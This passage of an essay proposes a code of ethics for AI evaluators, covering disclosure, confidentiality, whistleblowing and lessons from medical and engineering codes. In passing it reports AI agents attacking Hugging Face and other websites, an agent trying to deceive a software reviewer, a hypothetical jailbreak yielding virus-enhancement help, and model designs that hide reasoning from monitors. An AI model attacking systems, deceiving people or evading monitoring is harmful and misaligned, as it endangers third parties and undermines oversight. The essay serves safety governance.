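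The case for openness rests partly on what happened in July. Anthropic found its three victims because OpenAI had published its own failure. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because commercial models would not process material from the attack.

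The case for restraint is that nobody can take back a published method. OpenAI expects attackers to develop groups of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face and to use them deliberately. Withholding details may also protect victims. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others for the time being to avoid exposing the organisations its models had attacked.

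These arguments mostly apply to different parts of a finding. Other evaluators and the public need to know that a weakness exists and how serious it is, while attackers benefit most from the steps for exploiting it. OpenAI told the maker of its software service about one flaw on 6 July and published its full account seven weeks later. NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. But it also expects every paper to include enough information for others to reproduce the results, and its code doesn't specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

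A clause for evaluators could settle how much of a dangerous finding to publish: "An evaluator shall publish the existence and seriousness of a dangerous finding, but may withhold details that would help someone cause harm. The evaluator shall state in the report what kind of detail is missing, who has received it, and when they will reconsider withholding it." This would not work for every finding. Sometimes attackers can learn where to look just from the news that a model can do something. If the weakness is in an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, there may never be a fix that makes it safe to publish the withheld details.

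### People who take part in studies

Evaluators also need people, for example as volunteers in experiments or as graders of dangerous answers. The NeurIPS code requires appropriate pay for all participants, and at least the local minimum hourly rate for contract workers and people who do small crowdsourced tasks online. Authors must go through their institution's ethics review. If the institution has no review process, they may use an informal equivalent, such as a review by colleagues. This exception matters for small evaluation organisations, which may not have a review board.

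Many papers don't report whether their authors did any of this. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) counted how many papers at two large conferences collected data from people, and how many of those reported each practice.

| Conference | Papers with human participants | Reported independent review | Reported consent | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | 304 of 5,005 | 54% | 44% | 34% |
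| AAAI, 2021–2023 | 534 of 4,551 | 10% | 3% | 19% |

These figures measure only what the papers reported, so the other authors may still have gone through the review and obtained consent. But readers of most of these papers could not tell whether participants had agreed to take part. NeurIPS may do better because authors have to complete a checklist when they submit a paper, though McKee's counts can't establish that. If the checklist is the reason, an evaluators' association could get a similar improvement by adding just three lines to its standard report.

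McKee also asks what protection developers owe to people who review disturbing or toxic material to make a system safer for everyone else. A code could require evaluators to tell these people beforehand what they may see, and to let them stop without losing pay for the time they have worked. Researchers disagree about whether people who label data count as research participants, and the Association for Computational Linguistics treats the two groups as distinct. But the code should cover paid graders as well as volunteers, because violent text is just as upsetting to people hired to label it.

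The software reviewer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive was in effect also part of a study, without knowing about it or agreeing to it. AISI could have protected the reviewer only by keeping the agent from reaching them, not by improving its consent forms.

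## Confidentiality, disclosure and conflicts between duties

Evaluators sometimes withhold part of a finding because the details would help an attacker, but more often because they promised confidentiality. Before a developer shows outsiders an unreleased model, it usually asks them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to pass on what they learn. That promise can conflict with the duty to warn people about a danger.

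### Why evaluators and researchers owe confidentiality

Developers show evaluators more than they show the public because evaluators agree to keep some of it confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company shows evaluators commercial and security secrets that it won't publish, and the evaluators give the public evidence and conclusions instead. An evaluator who leaked the material would break a promise, and developers would probably show the next evaluator less. The logs may also contain customers' conversations with a model, which the customers never agreed to let an evaluator publish.

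Safety researchers employed by a developer owe it more confidentiality than outside researchers do. They handle its secrets every day, and trade secret law protects many of those secrets even where the employment contract doesn't mention them. But their job is to find dangers, and a ban on all outside contact would make them worse at it, because the person best able to check a suspected danger may work elsewhere.

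A developer can fairly ask evaluators and researchers to keep its training methods confidential, but it has no similar claim to their silence about a serious danger to people outside the agreement. A reasonable clause would let them break a confidence when the danger is serious and well supported by evidence, disclosure would help reduce it, and no smaller disclosure would be enough. A confidential report to a regulator would often be enough, and would preserve the trade secret.

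Confidentiality is hardest to handle when information is both a trade secret and evidence about safety. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* identifies this overlap as a key sticking point in negotiations. A model's architecture, or internal design, is one example. Some designs let a model reason at length while writing down fewer of its steps, which leaves less for the people monitoring it to read. Anthropic gives METR broad access to its systems but not to the architecture, so METR has to judge from the model's behaviour whether the design makes the model harder to oversee.

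### What the agreements allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. A tester may publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract, the tester's own work product and everything the tester learns about OpenAI's business. The duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they are trade secrets.

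The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires. They contain no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator, though the full contracts may. Because the terms are confidential, a tester who followed the excerpts literally could not tell readers which restrictions applied.

Testers have more freedom to publish once a model is released. OpenAI states in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that evaluators who independently test a released model may publish without approval. For tests before release, OpenAI makes the final decision on what goes into its system cards.

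The embedded arrangements of late 2026 give evaluators better terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work for which Transluce takes no payment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain its own limits publicly.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may publish | What the developer can keep out | How the evaluator can respond |
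|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts for tests before release | Non-commercial research that OpenAI approves in writing | Confidential information, including the contract's terms | No route in the published excerpts |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits | Confidential information, including evidence | Explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A report under its own editorial control | Non-public information; every result on internal-only models | Appeal to executives or a board committee; say publicly if restrictions affected the conclusions |
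| METR at Anthropic | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto | Narrowly defined passages | Question a redaction publicly without revealing the passage |

METR has the strongest publication rights of the four, and other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker ones. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier, such as SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the second and third can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.

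Redactions do less damage when readers can tell which conclusions they affect. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. That evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report. Readers still couldn't check the passages, but they could tell which conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

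Redactions should also expire. The Forum's open letter accepts only temporary ones, but Transluce's announcement gives no end date for OpenAI's. A code could tell evaluators to seek a term under which each redaction lapses after a year unless the developer justifies it again. Commercial secrets often lose much of their value in that time, but instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous would still be harmful to publish, so the developer would have little trouble renewing the redactions that protect the public.

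Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take a dispute there directly. Managers therefore can't keep a finding from the people who supervise them. The committee is still part of the organisation under review, and Transluce's terms don't require it to publish anything or tell a regulator. This matters most for internal-only models, on which Transluce may publish no results. The public can have a strong interest in models it can't yet use, since an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

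OpenAI also controls much of what evaluators can learn from its staff. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it hears in approved conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

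Requiring confirmation protects readers from office gossip and careless remarks. The approval list is harder to defend, because it keeps a worried employee from speaking to the evaluator in confidence. METR had proposed private staff interviews a month earlier. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

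Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility or security risks, or to protect intellectual property. Each ground is reasonable in some cases, but "technical infeasibility" could cover anything that is merely inconvenient to provide. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

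### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been urging AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning.

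The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to look for a leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was a researcher at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him as a contractor for the investigation. Some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to the site.

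Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Both men believe the real reason was their safety work.

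Wang, however, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work, had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the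 mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

No court, regulator or independent investigator appears to have made a public finding since. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might have used a forbidden channel without passing on any secret, and a company might have enforced its rule and also been glad to see a critic go.

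Disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice, protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the record that could have shown whether the researchers leaked anything. A code could deal with this in advance: "Before discussing non-public work, a safety researcher and an evaluator shall agree in writing with the developer on the permitted subjects and channels. Both shall keep the messages." The rule would slow ordinary technical conversation. It would also need an exception for reports to a public authority, because a stored message could identify a whistleblower.

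In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers themselves urged the company to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI did include METR among the assessors it named in November, but with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. The approved list of contacts gives staff a clearer rule, though probably not the one the researchers wanted. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised.

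### Three ways to settle a conflict

A code can rank its duties so that the higher one always takes precedence. Engineers' codes do this when they put public safety above everything else. A ranking is predictable, and an evaluator under pressure can point to it. But under a strict ranking, a tiny gain in safety would justify disclosing any secret, and since nearly everything about a powerful model has some bearing on safety, confidentiality would hardly ever count. Developers would respond by showing evaluators less. Drafters can avoid this by ranking safety first only above some threshold of danger, but then someone has to judge whether a case crosses it.

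The second method is to weigh the duties case by case. The philosopher W. D. Ross defended a version of it in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He called duties such as keeping promises and preventing harm "prima facie", meaning that each binds unless a weightier duty opposes it. Weighing can take account of everything relevant, including how bad the danger is and how much the secret is worth. But it is slow, its results are hard to predict, and a disciplinary committee can rarely show that someone weighed things wrongly. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also unknowingly give the developer's reasons too much weight.

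The third method, specification, narrows the duties until they no longer conflict. For example, "keep the developer's secrets" becomes "keep the developer's secrets, except that you may report a serious danger to a public authority". The drafters must foresee each case and write an exception for it, which makes the code longer.

Narrowing a clause in a code also does not change a contract the evaluator has already signed. If the contract forbids all disclosure, an evaluator who uses the code's exception can still face a lawsuit. The code therefore needs another clause: "An evaluator shall not sign an agreement that forbids reporting a serious danger to a public authority."

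### A serious hazard and a 90-day delay

Suppose a contracted evaluator tests a chatbot that millions of people already use. The evaluator finds a short series of ordinary questions that gets past the safeguards and produces real help with making a virus more dangerous. The developer agrees the problem is serious, says a fix will take time, and asks the evaluator to publish nothing for 90 days. The contract requires the developer's approval for any publication.

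*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A 90-day delay for this purpose is familiar from software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it.

Under a fixed ranking, public safety comes first, so the developer's embarrassment and its launch schedule don't count against publication. But safety is a reason both for and against publishing, because publishing the questions would help attackers, while silence would leave hospitals, regulators and customers unaware of the danger. The ranking therefore doesn't settle whether to publish. It gives a clear answer only on telling a government agency in confidence, which serves safety and reveals little to attackers.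 The evaluator should do that at once, even if it breaches the contract and may lead to a lawsuit.

**Balancing.** The evaluator has to compare the danger under each option. Let $a$ be the daily risk of serious misuse while the method stays secret and $b$ the daily risk once it is public. Let $F_d$ be the number of days until a fix if the evaluator waits, and $F_p$ the number if it publishes. Waiting is safer when

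$$a\,F_d < b\,F_p.$$

The figures below are invented, and the unit is the risk from one day of secrecy.

| Option | Daily risk | Days until a fix | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing for 90 days | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Publish everything now | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| Publish a warning without the method | 1.5 | 40 | 60 |

With these numbers, silence is safer than full publication, and a warning without the method is safer than either. If attackers had already discovered the questions and the daily risk under secrecy were 3, the total risk from silence would be 270, and full publication would clearly be safer. Silence and full publication are equally risky when the daily risk under secrecy is about 1.3.

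The calculation shows what the decision depends on, but the evaluator knows none of these numbers well. The developer knows most about how long a fix will take, but has a reason to overstate the time. It may also work more slowly if nobody is waiting for the fix. The calculation also leaves out the evaluator's promise to the developer, which has no obvious unit. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach opposite decisions, and developers would soon learn to hire the one less likely to disclose.

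Drafters who foresaw the case could have narrowed the duties by adding deadlines to the rule that evaluators publish a danger but may withhold the details: "An evaluator who finds a serious hazard shall tell the developer at once and a competent public authority within three days. Within ten days it shall publish that the hazard exists and how serious it is, unless this alone would help attackers. It shall withhold the method for up to 90 days while the developer works on a fix. The delay ends early if the developer stops work or attackers begin to use the method." This gives the developer most of what it asked for while still warning the public.

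Security researchers already use a similar compromise. Since 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero has announced which product it affects and when the 90 days will end, without giving technical details. But a software company can usually repair a flaw completely, while an AI developer may only make a dangerous answer harder to get. The clause would need a rule for when the fix is still partial after 90 days. It could let the evaluator extend the delay once, by 30 days, if an authority agreed.

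The clause also depends on the contract. Project Zero can set a deadline because it doesn't need the vendor's permission to publish. A contracted evaluator can do this only if it negotiated that right before the test. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, sets no strict timeline and allows disclosure without the vendor's consent in certain circumstances. Evaluators could reasonably ask OpenAI for equivalent terms.

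Narrowing gives the best answer to this case, mainly because the case is easy to foresee. If nobody outside the company could use the model, a public warning might do little good, and the report to an authority would matter more. For conflicts that no drafter expected, evaluators will have to weigh the duties, but a code can at least require them to write down their reasons at the time and consult someone with no stake in the contract.

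### Legal protection for whistleblowers

A code can require people to report a danger, but it can't stop an employer from dismissing them or a developer from suing them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

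The Act would apply only partly to the OpenAI dispute. METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company, so talking to METR would not by itself be a protected report. Balesni's warnings to a board member and a senior executive would have a better chance of protection, if he could show that they concerned the kind of danger the Act covers. Once an employee proves that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would then have had to produce its evidence of the mishandling, which it has so far kept private.

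A contracted evaluator is not the developer's employee, so that part of the Act doesn't cover them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects any individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law, and then the protection doesn't apply.

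The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, covering contractors and their staff as well as employees. It protects people who go public if an authority fails to act in time, normally three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. It too applies only to breaches of law, and only in the fields it lists. An evaluators' association could pay for legal advice before a member reports a danger, since few small nonprofits can quickly work out which of these laws covers them.

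### A safe harbour for uninvited testing

Many researchers test released models without signing a contract or non-disclosure agreement with the developer, but they have usually accepted its terms of service, which often forbid the behaviour that a safety test requires. A researcher who tries to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon looks much like a criminal, and the company may close the account or threaten to sue.

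Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed two protections for people who test in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow reasonable rules for disclosing their findings. Under a technical one, they would not suspend such researchers' accounts. Because a company can't easily tell researchers from attackers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, or that researchers could appeal against a suspension. They don't regard the companies' own research access programmes as a substitute, partly because the company decides who gets in.

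Vetting also answers the main objection, that attackers would claim to be researchers. An attacker could still get through, but only after giving a name to a university. Vetting disadvantages people without an institution behind them, such as independent testers and researchers in countries with few recognised universities.

Developers have agreed to parts of this proposal. OpenAI widened its legal safe harbour to include some research on model safety after seeing an early draft. It also invites hackers acting in good faith to report security flaws and pays for some of the reports. SecurityBrief describes a newer OpenAI channel for reporting failures in a model's behaviour, such as obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A reporting channel is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will leave the reporter's account open. None of the leading developers appears to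 have adopted the whole proposal, and they have been slowest to accept independent vetting.

A safe harbour can waive only the developer's own claims. If an independent tester's agent broke into someone else's website, as agents did in the summer of 2026, the website's owner could still sue.

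## Comparison with medical and engineering codes

Doctors and engineers faced most of these conflicts long before AI evaluators did. Their earliest codes dealt mainly with how members should treat clients and one another. Duties to research subjects and the public came later, often after a scandal. Evaluators could copy some of the resulting clauses unchanged, but others depend on institutions that evaluators don't have.

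### From the Hippocratic oath to the Belmont Report

The ancient Greek Hippocratic oath requires doctors to benefit their patients according to the doctors' own judgement. In 1803 the physician Thomas Percival proposed the first written code of medical ethics, after a dispute between doctors and administrators had crippled a Manchester hospital full of typhoid patients. The American Medical Association based its 1847 code on Percival's, according to Hoke (2007), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE). Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes the 1847 code as concerned only with professional conduct. It gave doctors a paternalistic duty to do as much good and as little harm as possible, and respect for patients' own choices became prominent only later.

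Doctors who do research can't simply follow the maxim "do no harm", because finding out which treatments are harmful exposes people to risk. Some researchers also did harm that the need for knowledge could not excuse. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service studied the course of untreated syphilis in 399 poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. It lied to them about the study's purpose and withheld penicillin even after doctors knew that it worked, as the encyclopedia entry *The Belmont Report* recounts. The study continued for 25 years after the 1947 Nuremberg Code, a set of standards for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners.

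In 1974 the US Congress created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) is probably the clearest published example of deriving duties from values. It names three principles and draws one practical requirement from each.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot. It leads to informed consent, which the commission divides into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission says volunteers need more information than doctors customarily give patients, because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. Telling them what a reasonable patient would want to know also seems too little, because they take on risks they don't need to take and may want to know more. The commission therefore tentatively suggests the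 standard of a "reasonable volunteer", someone deciding whether to help advance knowledge through a procedure that they do not need and that perhaps nobody fully understands.

Beneficence, an obligation to avoid harm and do good, requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits. They must ask whether they need human subjects at all and reduce the risks to those necessary for the research. No benefit can justify brutal treatment. Justice, meaning fairness in who bears the burdens and who gains, requires researchers to select subjects fairly. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the subjects were mostly poor ward patients, while private patients got most of the improved care. Researchers should therefore not choose people because they are easy to find or manipulate, and should generally choose adults before children.

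The Belmont Report's derivation of rules from principles is incomplete. The commission supports the principles only by calling them generally accepted in "our cultural tradition", which won't persuade someone from a different tradition. Many of the rules are also older than the report. Federal regulations on research subjects dated from 1974, and the commission notes that most research codes already listed what researchers should tell subjects. The commission was partly supplying reasons for existing rules, as AAAI could have done for the clauses it copied from ACM.

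One principle can also support opposite rules. Respect for persons seems to require both letting prisoners volunteer for research and protecting them from pressure to volunteer. The commission calls this a dilemma and leaves it unresolved. Beneficence is a reason both for and against studies that put children at more than minimal risk without directly helping them, because such studies may help other children later. The commission doesn't rank the three principles for cases where they conflict, and it offers no evidence that consent procedures prevent abuse.

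For AI evaluators, the most serious gap concerns people outside the study. Consent and fair selection protect the people a researcher recruits, and nobody recruited the website owners whom AI agents attacked in 2026. The requirement to weigh risks does extend to society at large. But testing an AI agent on the open internet is arguably closer to a social experiment than to a drug trial, and in a footnote the commission declines to make policy on "social experimentation" because its problems may differ substantially from those of medical research.

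Evaluators could still borrow from the report's first part, where the commission distinguishes research from ordinary treatment and says that any activity with an element of research should go through review. Developers have a similar problem separating evaluations from routine tests, since their staff test models constantly while building them. A code could say that a test counts as an evaluation if the company intends to publish the result or use it to decide on a release, whatever else the test is for.

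### How public safety became paramount in engineering

American civil engineers at first rejected written ethical rules. In 1877 ASCE's secretary, Gabriel Leverich, proposed a resolution declaring it unprofessional for engineers to keep working when an employer overruled them on serious risks to life and property. The board voted it down. Hoke explains that the society's leaders considered conduct a matter of personal honour and thought no respectable engineer would need the instruction.

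The first engineering codes mostly protected clients and colleagues. The six clauses of ASCE's 1914 code cover matters such as serving clients as a "faithful agent or trustee", not undercutting another engineer's fees and not advertising boastfully, and none mentions the public. The 1912 code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE), reprinted in Luegenbiehl and Davis's *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (1992), required members to treat the interests of a client or employer as their "first professional obligation". When the institute debated a draft, one speaker objected to the idea that an engineer might withdraw because of defects in the employer's equipment. He said the engineer's duty was to "stand by the apparatus and his employer" until the defects could be remedied (*Discussion at Niagara Falls*, 1907).

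The AIEE code did address safety. It told engineers to try to remedy dangerous defects and to inform the client or employer about them, but did not tell them to alert anyone else. The 1924 code of the American Association of Engineers, which hoped to unite the whole profession, went much further and called the duty to the public welfare "paramount to all other obligations". This is an early example of a paramount clause, which ranks one duty above all others in a code. The 1924 code also told engineers who report on a project to avoid any payment arrangement that might bias the report, about a century before the AI Evaluator Forum made a similar demand.

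Few engineers followed the association's lead. The AIEE code stayed essentially unchanged until 1950, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Engineering Ethics*, the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body of engineering societies, made public safety paramount only in 1974. ASCE did so in 1976.

Scandal and legal pressure, as well as principle, led to the changes of the 1970s. ASCE (2011) recalls that scandals had shaken public confidence in engineers, and that in 1975 the US Department of Justice told the society it intended to bring an antitrust action over three of its clauses. Clauses against competing on price were the main problem. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defended its own ban on competitive bidding up to the Supreme Court, where it lost in 1978. It had argued that engineers who underbid one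 another would cut corners and endanger the public.

That case matters for AI evaluators who want to agree on the terms they will accept. Under American law, a shared minimum fee would look much like the clause NSPE lost. A shared minimum testing time might raise similar questions, because longer tests cost more. Drafters should get legal advice before including either, since NSPE lost its clause even though the aim was to protect the public. Engineers have also disagreed about whether to act together at all. NSPE added a provision on strikes to its code in 1965, and until 2001 the code barred members from taking part in strikes or other "collective coercive action". A similar ban for evaluators would rule out the joint refusals that could give their code much of its force.

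Some clauses still in engineering codes would also harm evaluation. Under NSPE's code, engineers in private practice may not review another engineer's work for the same client unless that engineer knows about it or no longer works on the project. ASCE dropped its version of this rule in 1980. The same rule for evaluators would prevent the unannounced repeat tests that make false reports easier to detect.

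### When someone overrules the engineer

NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, last revised in 2019, begins its list of duties with the paramount clause, which requires engineers to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. If an engineer's judgement is overruled in circumstances that "endanger life or property", clause II.1.a requires the engineer to notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Another clause forbids engineers to sign plans that don't meet engineering standards. If the client insists, they must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. The code also forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without consent, unless the law or the code itself authorises or requires the disclosure.

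NSPE's ethics board, which publishes opinions on questions from members, applied an earlier version of these rules to a case much like a failed AI evaluation. A company had built an automated transit system that failed its final tests, and it decided to ship the system without telling the client about the failure. The board concluded that the manager in charge could not ethically stop at objecting, because the duty to protect the public outranked both loyalty and confidentiality. He had to exhaust every appeal inside the company and tell the company what he intended to do. Then he should inform the client and the responsible authorities. An evaluators' code could adopt this order almost unchanged, provided that it lets evaluators skip the internal appeals when the danger is immediate.

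NSPE concedes that the clause's phrase "appropriate authorities" gives engineers no clear guidance on whom to tell. The board's opinions fill in some of the detail. In a case about a defective fire alarm, described in NSPE's *Public Health and Safety*, the engineer had to tell the client first and then, if the client did nothing, the officials who enforce the fire code. An AI evaluator often has no equivalent officials to tell, and even where they exist, they may not respond. In another board case published by NSPE, an engineer warned a county official that a building might collapse, and the official did not return the call.

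### The Challenger launch decision

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed all seven people aboard, is a hard test for the clause. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the booster rockets. Earlier flights suggested that the O-rings eroded most in cold weather, and the forecast for the launch was close to freezing. As Luegenbiehl and Davis recount, engineers at the rocket company, Morton Thiokol, had hardly any test results below 40°F (about 4°C) and had to extrapolate. They unanimously recommended against launching. NASA managers asked the company to reconsider, and Robert Lund, the head of engineering in Davis's example, gave way to his superior, Jerald Mason.

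The engineer Roger Boisjoly had argued against the launch that night. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, he says he felt "totally helpless" and stopped arguing before the managers made their decision.

Read literally, clause II.1.a covers Boisjoly, because managers overruled him, but not Lund, who had the power to say no and gave way. It doesn't address someone who changes a recommendation under pressure, so only the paramount clause applies to Lund. That clause would have required him to keep to his objection unless he had learned something new about the seals.

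Older wordings fit the case even less well. An earlier version of the clause, in a case that the Online Ethics Center reprints, applied when "nontechnical authority" overruled an engineer, but Mason was an engineer. A later version covered dangers to "the public", and it is unclear whether that includes astronauts. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that the clause would protect almost nobody if "the public" meant everyone equally, because few dangers threaten everyone to the same degree, and that nobody could build a tunnel or an aeroplane if it meant anyone at all. After examining several readings, they conclude that it means people exposed to an engineer's work because they lack the information, knowledge or time to protect themselves.

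On this reading, the astronauts counted as members of the public for the O-rings, which nobody had warned them about, but not for the ice on the boosters, which they knew about. Lund could have met his duty either by refusing or by insisting that somebody brief the crew and let them decide. The second option amounts to informed consent, so the engineering code agrees with the Belmont Report on this point. An AI evaluator could rarely take that option, because they can't brief everyone a model might harm. NSPE's code now refers to danger to "life", which avoids the question of who the public is.

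Boisjoly would have had to warn someone other than the managers who had already heard him. According to the Online Ethics Center, another Thiokol manager learned at the launch that a NASA manager on the call had not reported the engineers' concerns to other NASA officials. So some people who could have acted on a warning never received one. But the clause doesn't specify whom to notify, and Boisjoly had one night to find the right person. It also requires only notification, so the launch would still have depended on what that person did.

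The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA had decided to launch on the basis of "incomplete and sometimes misleading information". During the inquiry its chairman, William Rogers, complained that many people had voted "maybe" or not at all. He said the process should require people to take a stand and should record the stand they take, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

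A clause for AI evaluators could combine this idea with a remedy for Lund's mistake: "An evaluator who changes a safety conclusion after discussing it with the developer shall record the earlier conclusion and the evidence that changed it." Evaluators could still correct errors that the developer points out, but an evaluator who changed a conclusion only because of pressure would have no evidence to record.

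NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval, so a refusal from Lund would probably have stopped the launch that day. AI evaluators usually lack this power, because a developer can generally release a model whatever an outside evaluator concludes.

### How the three occupations compare

AI evaluation is closer to engineering than to medicine, because the party that pays and the people at risk are usually different.

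| | Medicine | Engineering | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Usually the patient | An employer or a paying customer | Usually the developer; sometimes a government or donor |
| Main beneficiary | The patient | The client, and everyone who uses or lives near the work | Readers of the report and people exposed to the model |
| Settled knowledge | Standards of care tested over many years | Published standards for familiar designs, few for new ones | Some accepted methods, but often no agreed pass mark |
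| Licence | Needed to practise | Needed for some work; most American engineers have none | None |
| Discipline | Boards can take away a licence; patients can sue for malpractice | State boards can act against licensed engineers; societies rarely expel anyone | No general body; ForHumanity can withdraw its own certificate |
| Ability to refuse work | Strong, because any replacement answers to the same board | Strong where the law requires a licensed engineer's signature; weaker for employees | Weak, because the developer can hire someone else or nobody |

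Licensing explains much of the difference in the last row. If a licensed engineer refuses to approve an unsafe bridge, the client has to find another licensed engineer, who could lose their own licence for agreeing. Most engineers in industry have no such support. Luegenbiehl and Davis write that societies generally don't enforce their codes, and that an engineer who breaks one is likely to suffer only a bad conscience and the bad opinion of people who know. An occupation can therefore have a detailed code, a long history and wide respect even if most of its members aren't subject to formal discipline.

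### Mittelstadt's four missing conditions

By 2019, many published statements on AI ethics had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt warned against taking comfort from this. He argued that principles influence doctors because medicine has common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with shared norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong accountability. He found none of these in AI development, so he doubted that principles would work as well there. His argument concerns developers, and each part of it applies differently to evaluators.

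Medicine's common aim is the patient's health. Doctors may disagree about what health is, but at some level they and their patients want the same thing. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests before their own. An AI company's fiduciary duties are to its shareholders, and it has no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first. Hospitals also have to balance their books, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' interests to do so, and that AI has no comparable framework for protecting its users.

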